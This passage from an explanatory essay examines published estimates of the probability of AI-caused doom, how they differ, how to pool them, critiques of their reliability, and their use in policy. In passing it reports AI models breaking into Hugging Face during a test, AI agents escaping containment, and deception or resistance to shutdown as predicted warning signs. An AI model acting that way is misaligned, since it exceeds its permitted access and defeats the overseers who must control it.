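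| Dario Amodei, September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None | None stated |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2025 | Near-certain | Everyone dies | None | Superintelligence is built with present methods |
| Geoffrey Hinton, December 2024 (old) | 10% to 20% | Human extinction | Thirty years | None stated |
| Geoffrey Hinton, June 2024 (old) | Above 50% | "The existential threat" | None | None stated |
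| Roman Yampolskiy, spring 2024 (old) | 99.999999% | Extinction, enslavement or similar | None | None stated |

Only Hubinger's, Coxon's and Hinton's figures are for the same event and the same deadline. Hinton gave his on BBC Newsnight on 9 September, when he accepted 10% as a fair guess at the risk that AI wipes out humanity in the next ten years. But he and Coxon both spoke after Hubinger's number had become news, so their agreement with it may not be independent.

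The figures given by Hinton, Hubinger, Amodei and Yudkowsky aren't all estimates of the same thing, although International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) describes them that way. Amodei's 25%, which he gave to Axios, covers anything that goes very badly, so he could still put extinction at 2%. Yudkowsky's near-certainty is conditional on somebody building superintelligence with present methods. If he thought there was a 40% chance that governments would prevent this, his unconditional figure could be below 60%.

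Lists usually credit Yudkowsky with "above 95%", but he rejects single p(doom) figures, and Astral Codex Ten (2023) wrote only that he "seems to think" the risk is above 90%. Hinton has attributed 99.999% to him. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky's book, denies this and says that five nines would be an insane degree of confidence. Scribner gives 99.99% as the estimate of Yampolskiy, who directs a computer security laboratory at the University of Louisville. That leaves one chance in 10,000 of avoiding doom. TweakTown's *AI safety expert predicts a 99.999999% chance of p(doom)* puts his estimate of that chance at one in 100 million.

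LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who now runs his own AI company, considers any number a wild guess. Lists often give his estimate as "below 0.01%", based on a 2024 remark that AI is less likely than an asteroid to wipe people out. He also compared AI with nuclear war, but that comparison sets a looser limit. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 4% chance that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, so someone who agreed with them could make the same comparison and still have a p(doom) of 1%.

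Ranges can also mean different things. Irving, a former chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, long gave 10% to 90% because he couldn't narrow it further. He then decided that the honest answer was the middle, 50%, according to remarks relayed by Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) says he isn't claiming precision and that people's actions over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome. Lists record his 50% as conditional on superintelligence, though in his essay he writes only of everyone dying "because of the development" of such systems.

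Irving's range expresses uncertainty about one event, so its midpoint is a usable estimate. Aaronson's range of 5% to 50% depends on how one defines doom, so its midpoint, 27.5%, is not his probability of any specific outcome. Dates also matter because estimates change. The 2023 list put Aaronson's at 2%, and Robins's rose from about 3% to 17% in fourteen months, although the chain of steps behind it changed much less.

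Even figures that one person gives in a single conversation may not be interchangeable. In Undark's *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (2024), Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance of AI killing everyone at about 20% and the chance of some sort of catastrophe at 70%. A compiler could make him look close to Hinton by copying the first number or close to Yudkowsky by copying the second.

### Hinton's own impression and his adjusted estimate

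Hinton gave his figure of above 50% at a question-and-answer session in June 2024. He said he didn't usually mention it, because other people thought the risk was lower. He found 10% to 20% plausible after taking into account the opinions of everybody he knew. The higher figure is his own impression, like Robins's inside view, and he gets the lower one by allowing for the chance that others are right.

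The adjusted figure is usually better for deciding what to do, since other informed people's disagreement is evidence, but the unadjusted one is more useful for combining several people's views. Suppose Hinton's own impression is 50% and three colleagues privately think 2%, 3% and 5%. He reports the average of the four, 15%, as his estimate. An outsider who averages his 15% with the colleagues' figures gets about 6%. Hinton's own judgement now has a sixteenth of the weight instead of a quarter, because both he and the outsider have averaged it with the same colleagues. If all four had adjusted their answers this way, they would all have said 15%, and nobody could have told from those answers that their impressions differed by a factor of 25.

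Treating Hinton's two figures as independent evidence is also a mistake, because the adjusted figure already includes his own impression, along with the opinions of people who may appear elsewhere on the same list. A reader who starts at 1% and triples the odds on learning that Hinton is worried reaches about 3%. If the reader then finds his other figure and triples the odds again, the estimate rises to about 8%, though Hinton has given no new reason.

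Hinton's 10% to 20% has also been reported as the chance of different events. Currier (2024) reproduces a Guardian report in which it is the chance of human extinction within three decades. In TechSpot's account, it is the chance that AI systems "will take over", and Hinton calls it "just a wild guess". If a takeover leads to extinction a quarter of the time, as Redwood Research estimates, a 10% to 20% chance of takeover would add only 2.5 to 5 percentage points to the chance of extinction. Hinton may have meant the same rough level of concern each time, so the different wordings may not reflect a change of mind.

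Colleagues' opinions also overlap. Zeteo collected warnings from nine AI researchers and executives, several of them at Anthropic, where they read and discuss the same internal results. If n people are equally reliable and any two people's errors have correlation r, averaging their estimates is only as informative as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. For nine people and an assumed correlation of 0.5, that is 9/5, or 1.8 independent estimates.

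### How pooling changes the answer

Suppose five people estimate the same event, with the same deadline and conditions, and answer 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 50% and 95%. Their arithmetic mean is 156.1/5, or about 31%, and their median is 10%. A third method is the geometric mean of the odds. One turns each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the five results and takes the fifth root:

(0.001 × 0.0101 × 0.111 × 1 × 19)^(1/5) ≈ 0.116

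Odds of 0.116 to 1 correspond to a probability of 0.116/1.116, or about 10%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds rather than the probabilities avoids an inconsistency. The geometric mean of the five probabilities of doom is about 5%, and that of the five probabilities of avoiding doom is about 47%, so they add up to about 52% instead of 100%.

Small changes to the group affect the three methods very differently:

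| The five estimates | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 31% | 10% | 10% |
| 95% becomes 99.999999% | 32% | 10% | 72% |
| 0.1% becomes 0.0001% | 31% | 10% | 3% |
| A sixth person also says 95% | 42% | 30% | 21% |

The arithmetic mean is defensible for someone who thinks one of the five people is right but has no idea which. But the two highest answers, 50% and 95%, contribute 29 points to the mean, so it would be 29% even if the other three people had all said zero. Anyone who uses it should have some reason to take those two answers as seriously as the rest.

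The median makes more sense when some extreme answers may be careless or chosen for effect. Adding more nines to Yampolskiy's estimate, for example, would not change it. But the median doesn't reflect how high the high estimates are. It can also jump when one person is added if there is a wide gap near the middle, as it does from 10% to 30% with the sixth person.

The geometric mean of odds suits a group of careful people whose very small and very large probabilities are meaningful. Changing one person's estimate from 0.1% to 1% moves it substantially but barely changes the arithmetic mean. If a discovery doubles everyone's odds of doom, the pooled odds also double, and the pooled probability rises from 10% to 19% whether people update before or after pooling. The arithmetic mean gives 37% if each person updates first, but 48% if the estimates are averaged first and the odds are then doubled.

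Its weakness is that one overconfident person can control the result. The second row of the table replaces 95% with 99.999999%, the higher of Yampolskiy's two figures, which raises the pooled probability to 72%. With his other figure, 99.99%, it would be 29%. Few people could tell from introspection which of the two described how sure they were. A single answer of exactly 0%, which lists attribute to the investor Marc Andreessen, makes the pooled probability zero unless someone else answers 100%, in which case the method gives no result.

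No method can sensibly combine the ten published figures, because they describe different events. Someone who wanted a pooled estimate would have to ask each speaker for a personal impression of how likely one precisely stated event is, and count each speaker once. They should also publish the individual answers, because an average doesn't show how much people disagree. The five people in the example disagree, but their mean is the same as if they had all said 31%.

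### Motives, and whose numbers get published

Many people took Hubinger's post for marketing. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and Axios said the sale could value it at $2 trillion. GZERO Media argues that describing models as all-powerful builds excitement before such a sale, and that a slower pace would suit companies struggling to finance and build data centres. Other critics suspect that the biggest companies want regulation that would protect them from smaller rivals.

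These incentives are real but don't explain the September statements very well. Coxon left after four months, and Anthropic's staff have to stay for six before they own any shares, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Drake Thomas, who still works at Anthropic, wrote that he would give up all his equity for a 1% higher chance of humanity surviving. Zeteo reasonably asks whether he and his colleagues will give up their shares once they are worth billions. Hinton left Google before he began warning the public, and Irving spent his most recent years in government. Giving up money is good evidence that someone is sincere, but it doesn't show that they are right.

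Insiders' stake in AI can also lower the estimates they give. Coxon says that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press while expressing fear in private. People who think their work might kill everyone have to justify continuing it, at least to themselves, and a lower estimate makes that easier. Companies may also worry about lawsuits and regulators. NDTV reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke in May 2026 of a "non-zero chance" of AI killing everyone, a phrase compatible with almost any estimate.

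Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* marks the people who lead or co-founded companies building advanced AI as having a conflict of interest, and adds that this is not an accusation of dishonesty. The label is useful, but it covers only one kind of stake, and people outside these companies have others. Campaigners sell books about the danger, safety researchers depend on funders who believe in it, and sceptical academics may have a reputation to protect.

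Fear of looking foolish probably keeps many estimates low. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have said that the time to panic would be when AI agents escaped containment and solved Millennium Prize problems. Both have now happened, and he complains that people keep inventing reasons why the latest achievement doesn't count. He admits that AI doom sounds like an apocalyptic religion and that he was wrong about how important the subject would be. Other people never produce an estimate because they avoid the subject, fearing that it might demand something of them. Gowers put off reading about extinction for the same reason he had never read Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation*, which someone had told him nobody could finish without becoming a vegetarian.

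Readers can allow for a person's motives by adjusting the odds. If hype had doubled the odds behind a stated 10%, the person's actual estimate would be about 5%. If caution had halved them, it would be about 18%. Either correction matters much less than changing the outcome being estimated from "everyone dies within ten years" to "things go really, really badly".

Selection may skew these estimates more than dishonesty does. People who are almost certain that AI will kill everyone tend not to take jobs building it, and people who think the danger is imaginary tend not to join alignment teams, so both groups are probably underrepresented among Hubinger's colleagues. Journalists then choose whom to quote. Zeteo's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, which set out to collect warnings, quotes only people who signed a 2023 statement about the risk of extinction. Three of the five experts in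 The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* said no. Alarm inside the industry does extend well beyond the people reporters quote. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports that more than 1,300 staff at AI companies signed a July letter asking the US government to support international efforts to pace AI development, though the signatories were not asked for a probability.

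Lists of p(doom) figures also leave out people who know about the means a hostile AI might use to kill everyone. A CNN article republished by Scripps News quoted Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, and Herbert Lin, a Stanford scholar who works on nuclear risk. Xing said that making and spreading a lethal virus requires so many exact steps that an attempt would more likely fail. Lin said that very few AI people know anything about nuclear weapons. Nate Soares, who wrote the book with Yudkowsky, replied that a self-improving AI could invent its own methods and weapons. Xing and Lin gave no percentages, so an average of published figures would include Yampolskiy's 99.999999% but would not reflect their objections.

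## Whether these probabilities deserve trust

Xing and Lin criticised the extinction argument without offering a percentage, and many other critics think nobody should offer one. The most detailed case for this view is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in 2024 and reissued in October 2026. They argue that governments shouldn't base policy on these estimates because nobody has a sound way to produce them or to tell whose are better.

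### Three ways to justify a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor begin by arguing that a government that restricts people's freedom because of a forecast has to tell them why it believes the forecast, which it can't do without the forecaster's reasons. They consider this a core principle of liberal democracy, in which the state should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone who gives odds on a horse race doesn't have to explain them, because people are free to ignore the odds, whereas they have to obey a law. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a restriction on openly releasing AI models, which would make people and companies who would benefit from those models give them up because of a speculative danger.

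They see only three ways to convince a sceptic that a probability is right. One is to count similar cases, as an insurer does when it estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of other drivers in the same city. These cases are called a reference class, and choosing them always takes some judgement. An insurer's estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers it counts, but that is accurate enough to run a business. Choosing a reference class is harder for political events. Tetlock, the forecasting researcher, points out that a Greek exit from the euro would have been the first of its kind, but that forecasters could still have compared it to failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced currency conversions.

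For AI extinction, people have used the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as precedents. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps predict whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it. Freitas Groff's estimates from precedents support their argument, since different ways of combining the same cases gave probabilities from 0.03% to 4% for extinction by 2070. The highest estimate is more than a hundred times the lowest, whereas the insurer's estimates vary by a fifth.

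Another way is to calculate the probability from a tested theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* describes a similar case from 1942, when scientists working on the atomic bomb wondered whether an explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the air would lose energy faster than the reactions could release it. They did this although an atomic explosion had no precedent, so a reference class isn't necessary if people understand the mechanism well enough.

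No such theory exists for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing AGI would need by comparing it with the human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind these estimates much weaker than the ones about asteroids, and the estimates don't address loss of control.

The remaining basis for these probabilities is personal judgement, which varied widely in the 2022 tournament. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. A quarter of the superforecasters answered above 1%, and another quarter answered close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found the kind of speculation anyone might produce, such as an AI lowering the Earth's temperature to help its computers run faster. They conclude that forecasters who rely on judgement still need evidence from past cases or theory,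 and are only avoiding having to explain that evidence.

This argument is convincing about loss of control, but less so about some other parts of the problem. Companies have often rushed products to market, so one of Carlsmith's six steps has plenty of precedents, and laboratories can test whether current models deceive people. A forecaster can therefore justify the estimates for some steps quite well. But if the probability of another step could be anywhere from 1% to 50%, the final probability also varies fifty-fold, however much the forecaster knows about the rest.

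Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree that people can assign probabilities to unique events. They object that the existing estimates for AI extinction lack justification, though that could change. They don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone or ask them to stop publishing. They don't object to such forecasts in academic work, and think companies may find them helpful. They also support forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

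### How long a track record would have to be

A forecaster who can't explain an estimate might still earn trust by having been right before, but for rare events the track record has to be surprisingly long.

Suppose Erin and Frank each give many different events a 1% chance. Erin's events happen 1% of the time, so she is well calibrated, while Frank's happen 3% of the time. On average, 100 forecasts would produce one event for Erin and three for Frank, but luck can easily hide the difference. Erin has an 18% chance of seeing exactly two events and Frank has a 23% chance, so a record with two events barely helps us tell whose it is.

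After 300 forecasts, Erin should expect three events and Frank nine. A judge who flags anyone with seven or more has a 3% chance of wrongly flagging Erin and an 80% chance of catching Frank. The standard formula in *Sample sizes required*, from NIST's US government statistics handbook, gives a similar number, about 290 forecasts for a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection. Comparing two people when nobody knows whether either is well calibrated takes about 770 forecasts from each.

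These must be 770 forecasts of "1%" on events that don't all depend on the same thing. The 2022 tournament had 172 questions, and the institute has scored 38 of them.

Lower probabilities need even longer records. Process Excellence Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3* gives factories the rule that 300 tests without a failure provide 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. A product with a 1% failure rate would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99^300). The superforecasters' median for AI extinction by 2030 was 0.0001%. Showing with 95% confidence that a type of event is rarer than that would take about three million cases in which it didn't happen.

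Narayanan and Kapoor use a more extreme example. Forecaster F knows and reports the true probability of every event. Forecaster G does the same, but reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F is the better forecaster, but each would need to make about a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of scoring better under the logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score. They conclude that nobody could detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates rare risks.

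The numbers are that high mainly because F and G answer different questions, so luck on ordinary events outweighs the small difference between them. If they answered the same questions, their scores would be identical wherever the true probability was at least 1%, and roughly a hundred thousand forecasts would be enough with either rule. Large exaggerations are also much easier to detect than this example suggests. If the events that someone calls 1% likely happen one time in a million, then almost certainly none of 300 such events will happen, which is good evidence that 1% is too high.

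It therefore seems possible to measure skill at forecasting rare events, especially for AI forecasters, which can answer far more questions than people can. But Narayanan and Kapoor also object that skill at forecasting other events may not carry over to AI extinction. An excellent record on elections, for example, is no reason to believe someone who forecasts that aliens will land within a year. Even a perfect record on a hundred thousand rare events wouldn't remove this objection, because none of them would be AI extinction. The tournament's results so far support the objection, since accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-term risk.

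If the estimates are uninformative, the low ones are too, which also undercuts some critics' preference for the superforecasters' lower estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor say that if people must rely on one group, it should be the superforecasters, because trained forecasters have done better than specialists in the past. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz also thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, according to The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), but she says that "we are clueless" and that predictions vary widely as a result.

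### Falsifiability and near-misses

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, makes a more basic objection. She told CNN that scientific claims have to be falsifiable "precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments", so people must be able to prove or disprove them. Xing said that loose reasoning is fine in conversation, but that legislation needs a chain of physical evidence with measurable consequences.

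Soares's reply to such critics makes this problem worse. Khlaaf pointed out that nuclear facilities keep their systems off the public internet, and that someone had to carry the Stuxnet worm into an Iranian facility on a USB drive. Soares answered that the worry is an AI that could start with almost nothing and end up with its own nuclear weapons. If every obstacle gets an answer like this, no fact about present defences could count against the prediction.

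However, no single outcome can disprove any probability between 0 and 100%. An estimate of 0.01% is as hard to test as one of 10%, so Khlaaf's standard rules out reassuring numbers along with alarming ones. People can still test the theory behind a number. If the argument for doom is right, then before AIs can kill anyone, they should show behaviour such as evading oversight or resisting shutdown.

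Near-misses can serve as partial tests of this kind. Suppose the chance that an AI would break into another company's systems during a test by the end of 2026 was 60% under the worried theory and 10% under the sceptical one. OpenAI's models then broke into Hugging Face. The break-in was six times as likely under the worried theory, so it should multiply the odds in favour of that theory by six. A reader who had thought the worried theory 10% likely to be right should now think it 40% likely. The probability of extinction is a separate figure, because it also depends on what people do next.

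Such a test works only if both sides write down their predictions beforehand. Otherwise, people can fit the same incident into either theory. Robins, for instance, treated the limited incidents of 2026 partly as good news, because laboratories and governments reacted to them. The 75 questions that McCaslin and colleagues collected are useful because people said in advance how the answers would change their minds.

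IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study by MIT researchers that allows a larger test of expert forecasts. In late 2025, 272 experts considered 24 types of AI risk and judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe meant over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of avoiding all of these catastrophes would be below 15% (0.9^18). Reaching 2030 without one would therefore be some evidence that the experts worry too much, but not very strong evidence, because the risks are surely connected. People may also disagree about whether damage to democracy was bad enough to count.

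### Whether a percentage misleads people

Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". She argues that the percentage makes a guess look as authoritative as a real statistic, such as the chance of rain, which rests on physics and long records. When a famous AI researcher gives a p(doom), the public can rely only on the researcher's reputation, not on a method. She also thinks averaging many such guesses just produces another guess.

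*Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026) makes the same complaint about Hubinger's figure. Gold, a software engineer, says that journalists and the public hear "10%" from Anthropic's head of alignment science and assume it is an expert's estimate. Hubinger, who finished college in 2019, has no equivalent of the earlier outbreaks and well-tested biology that epidemiologists could draw on when they made forecasts about COVID-19. Gold thinks people in AI companies should warn the public and explain how things could go wrong, but leave out the number.

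Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* argues that a percentage is only a clearer version of the words people would use anyway, and doesn't imply that the speaker has studied anything. In its example, a team of engineers reports on whether people can reach Mars by 2050. They might call it "very unlikely", but reaching Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by then is also very unlikely. The team could invent more phrases for degrees of unlikelihood, or it could say "5%". The same percentage can reflect different amounts of evidence. The chance of heads is 50% for a fair coin, and also for a coin that someone suspects is biased without knowing in which direction. Listeners who want to know how much evidence there is can ask.

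A Metaculus employee who replied to Narayanan and Kapoor illustrated the advantage of numerical forecasts over words with the weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility", while Al Jazeera published an article saying Russia would not invade. The Metaculus estimate rose from 34% in mid-December to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, thirteen days before the invasion.

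Alexander's argument settles what a speaker may mean by 10%, but Gold's complaint is about how listeners understand the number, and many of them don't know to ask about the evidence. *We're all going to die?*, an essay on AI risk and international politics, takes a sensible middle position. It argues that treating a p(doom) like lottery odds creates an illusion of precision, but that anyone may give a number as long as everybody understands that it expresses personal confidence.

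Alexander also says that someone with no knowledge about whether AI could destroy the world should answer 50%. This seems wrong, because the answer depends on how the person divides up the possibilities. Splitting the probability equally between doom and no doom gives doom 50%, while splitting it equally among Aaronson and Barak's five scenarios gives Paperclipalypse 20%. Someone who knows nothing has no basis for preferring either answer, which is one reason some philosophers want to represent complete ignorance with something other than a single number.

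### Whether the question is worth asking

A LessWrong writer who accepts that AI may well cause extinction still calls p(doom) a dumb meme. The writer thinks the term is ambiguous and leads people to exchange conclusions when they should exchange evidence. In the writer's example, an imaginary pessimist called Gloomer starts with odds of 99 to 1 that humanity will go extinct, based only on his gloomy temperament. He then learns about a promising alignment technique, and his odds fall to 9 to 1. His p(doom) of 90% sounds like bad news, even though the evidence he has just learned favours survival by 11 to 1. A listener who started at 50% and found that evidence equally convincing would drop to about 8%.

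The writer also shares the worry that forecasts can be self-fulfilling. If a husband tells his wife there is an 8% chance that they will divorce within five years, she may doubt his commitment and raise her own estimate.

Shapira's defence of p(doom) as a crude first question holds up despite these complaints, because the answers still distinguish people who say 0.1% from people who say 10% to 90%. He puts its value at about one bit of information, as much as the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. That is modest, but he finds that people's policy views often follow from it. Without numbers, two people can both say that they "take the risk seriously" and argue for an hour about regulation before they discover that one considers extinction a hundred times as likely as the other. Once they know, they can turn to evidence like Gloomer's. The LessWrong writer also reports the blogger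 Zvi Mowshowitz's defence that the term is at least catchy enough to get people thinking about a subject they would otherwise ignore.

Harford asks what such forecasts are for. Some are small talk, like predicting a football result. Others attract attention or build a reputation. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, tried to apply Newton's physics to the economy. The method didn't work especially well, but he succeeded by advertising the predictions that came true. Forecasts can also help people make decisions, though even an accurate one may not be enough. Harford describes a maker of mainframe computers whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. Their forecast might have been perfect, but it didn't show that people would want laptops and games consoles instead of mainframes. He wonders whether exchanging p(doom) figures starts serious conversations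 about AI or helps people avoid them.

Shapira's defence only partly answers this. A government would prepare differently for an engineered disease, a slow loss of control and a war, but a p(doom) of 20% doesn't show which of these is the danger. The number can start a useful conversation, but someone still has to ask which danger the forecaster has in mind.

### Acting without a number

The most common reply to all these critics is that refusing to give a number doesn't prevent anyone from relying on one. Suppose a safety measure would halve the risk of extinction, and its cost is 1% as bad as extinction would be. Weighing costs against benefits, a government should adopt the measure if the risk is above 2% and reject it if the risk is lower. Officials who reject it because they distrust the probabilities act as they would if they were confident that the risk was below 2%.

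Narayanan and Kapoor use numbers themselves when they write that Khan's 15% is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call optimistic, which puts their threshold for optimism at roughly 0.015%. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. In a comment on AI Snake Oil, their blog at the time, Aryeh Englander argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and Englander replied that policies should also help if it is high.

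Their discussion of bias has a similar gap, because it leaves out reasons why the estimates might be too low. They suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and partly because a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment to the cause. They add that the logarithmic rule, which Metaculus uses, gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% about something that then happens, so cautious forecasters have a reason to give higher estimates. That incentive doesn't apply to extinction, since nobody would be left to impose the penalty. They justify the omission by saying that advocates use high estimates to justify restrictions and so have to prove them. That is a reasonable rule about who has to justify a restriction, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low. Their later work contains a related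 idea, that people can set some risks apart as "speculative" and give them lower priority, and AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to it.

In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, Masrani offers a way to make decisions without probabilities. People propose several courses of action, then repeatedly criticise and improve them, spending more time on more important decisions. They choose the idea that best survives, and continue the process if more than one is left. Most people probably make important decisions in roughly this way. But an obvious criticism of a costly safety measure is that the danger is too unlikely to justify it, and it is hard to see how anyone could assess that criticism without some idea of how likely the danger is.

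Even so, the idea of an implicit number proves less than its supporters sometimes suggest. Rejecting the measure in the example implies only that the risk is below 2%, which could mean 1% or one in a million. A decision-maker needs to know only which side of a threshold the risk is on, and for some decisions not even that. Gowers, for example, doesn't know how high the risk is but supports research that might lower it by a tenth of a percentage point, though that figure is also a guess.

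### Giving a range instead

If a decision depends only on whether a probability is above or below a threshold, people can give a range of probabilities and check whether all of it lies on one side. Philosophers and statisticians call the general approach imprecise probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* represents a person's belief by a set of probability functions instead of one. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) defines such a set, called a credal set, as a closed, convex set of probability measures. "Convex" means that the set contains every mixture of its members, and "closed" means that it includes its end points. For a single event such as extinction, a credal set is an interval, such as 1% to 50% inclusive. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) notes that a set with only one member is an ordinary probability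 and a set with every possible member represents complete ignorance.

A credal set includes every reasonable value but doesn't specify how likely each one is. The distributions that Bates recommends do specify this, so each has an average that someone can bet on.

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) explains how to bet with a credal set, which is a set of probabilities used in place of a single one. Suppose one urn holds equal numbers of red and black balls, and another holds them in unknown proportions. Someone who assigns a single probability to drawing red from each urn would, by symmetry, choose 50% for both, and should pay the same for a ticket on either. Yet many people prefer the urn whose contents they know. A credal set allows for this preference. If a ticket pays $100 for a red ball and the chance of red in the unknown urn is between 30% and 70%, someone who judges the bet by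 its worst-case probability will pay at most $30 for it, compared with $50 for the known urn.

The cost of this approach becomes clear when the range is wide. Take someone who puts the risk of extinction at anywhere from 1% to 50%, and a safety measure that would halve it. The benefit is then worth between 0.5% and 25% of the loss that extinction would cause. If the measure costs less than 0.5% of that loss, every probability in the range supports adopting it, and if it costs more than 25%, none does. In between, the range gives no answer, and the person has to choose a rule:

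| How to decide with a range of 1% to 50% | Adopt the measure if it costs less than this share of the loss from extinction |
|---|---|
| Every probability in the range must favour it | 0.5% |
| Use the geometric mean of the two ends' odds, about 9% | 4.6% |
| Use the midpoint, 25.5% | 12.8% |
| Choose the option with the better worst case | 25% |

The highest threshold is fifty times the lowest, just as the top of the range is fifty times the bottom. The person has been honest about their uncertainty, but the argument is now over which rule to use instead of which probability. The second and third rules turn the range back into a single number. The worst-case rule treats the person as if they were sure that the risk was 50%, so lowering the bottom of the range from 1% to one in a million would not change its result.

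The result of requiring unanimity depends on what people treat as the default. If the measure were already in force and the question was whether to repeal it, the same rule would mean keeping it unless it cost more than 25% of the loss. Narayanan and Kapoor's demand that advocates of restrictions prove their case works much like this rule, with unrestricted development as the default. A narrower range of probabilities leaves fewer measures undecided. Carla, the hypothetical forecaster, considered anything from 5% to 25% reasonable, so she is undecided only about measures that cost between 2.5% and 12.5% of the loss.

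New evidence may not narrow the range either. The usual method is to update each probability in the set separately. If an alarming incident triples the odds of doom, 1% becomes about 3% and 50% becomes 75%, which widens the range. The range will narrow only if the evidence affects the high probabilities differently from the low ones, for instance because they come from theories that made different predictions. For the same reason, the sceptical and concerned forecasters in the institute's follow-up found few questions that would bring them closer together.

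The philosopher Adam Elga objects that people with imprecise probabilities can turn down a guaranteed profit. Suppose that someone gives a 1% to 50% chance that AI will cause a certain disaster by 2030. One bet wins $25 if the disaster happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. Another loses $20 if it happens and wins $15 if it doesn't. If the person judges each bet by the probability in that range that makes it look worst, each has a negative expected value, so they refuse the first and then the second. Taking both would have earned them $5 whether or not the disaster happened. Someone with a single probability would always accept at least one of the bets. Chandler replies in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that Elga hasn't established his case against imprecise probabilities. Other defenders say that a person deciding about the second bet doesn't have to make up for refusing the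 first. That may be true, but a cautious person who knew that both bets were coming would surely want to take them as a pair.

Seamus Bradley prefers imprecise probabilities to single ones and defends them against several criticisms. He also examined the rules proposed for making decisions with them, including for climate policy. He describes his conclusions as largely negative, because decisions under such severe uncertainty are bound to be difficult.

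## Using the numbers to decide how fast to build

Anyone choosing between policies needs to know how much each would change p(doom) and p(zoom), which can't be inferred from either figure alone. Someone who puts p(doom) at 2% may have a very good reason to support a safety measure they think would halve the risk, while someone who puts it at 90% and thinks nobody can lower it has no reason to.

Both probabilities matter because policies that lower p(doom) can raise or lower p(zoom). In an invented example, the current chances are 20% doom, 60% zoom and 20% neither. A research programme would change them to 15%, 65% and 20%, while a permanent ban on superintelligence would change them to 5%, 10% and 85%. The ban lowers the chance of doom more, but it also removes most of the chance of zoom. If doom is worth 0 and a future with neither event is worth 1, the research programme has the higher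 expected value whenever zoom is worth more than about 1.18. Two people could agree on every probability and still choose differently if one expects superintelligence to make life ten times better and the other expects only a slight improvement.

### When 2% and 17% support the same policy

A commenter on Hanania's article argued that people who put the chance of extinction at 2% and at 17% should support very similar policies, since both should try to make the risk hundreds of times smaller. This is right for measures with small downsides. Halving the risk removes 1 percentage point by the first estimate and 8.5 by the second, so both people should support a measure that does this if its downsides are 0.1% as bad as extinction, but only the person at 17% should if they are 3% as bad.

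They may also disagree about whether to build superintelligence at all. If nobody could reduce the risk further and the benefits justified a risk of at most 5%, the person at 2% would build it and the person at 17% would not.

Deciding how fast to build superintelligence requires an estimate of the risk of extinction if it is built. If a p(doom) of 2% comes from a 10% chance of superintelligence and a 20% chance of extinction if it arrives, the figure to weigh against the benefits is 20%, because most of the futures without extinction have no superintelligence and so none of its benefits. Another of Hanania's commenters made this point, adding that an AI clever enough to cure all diseases is also much more likely to be capable of killing everyone.

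### How much risk faster growth could justify

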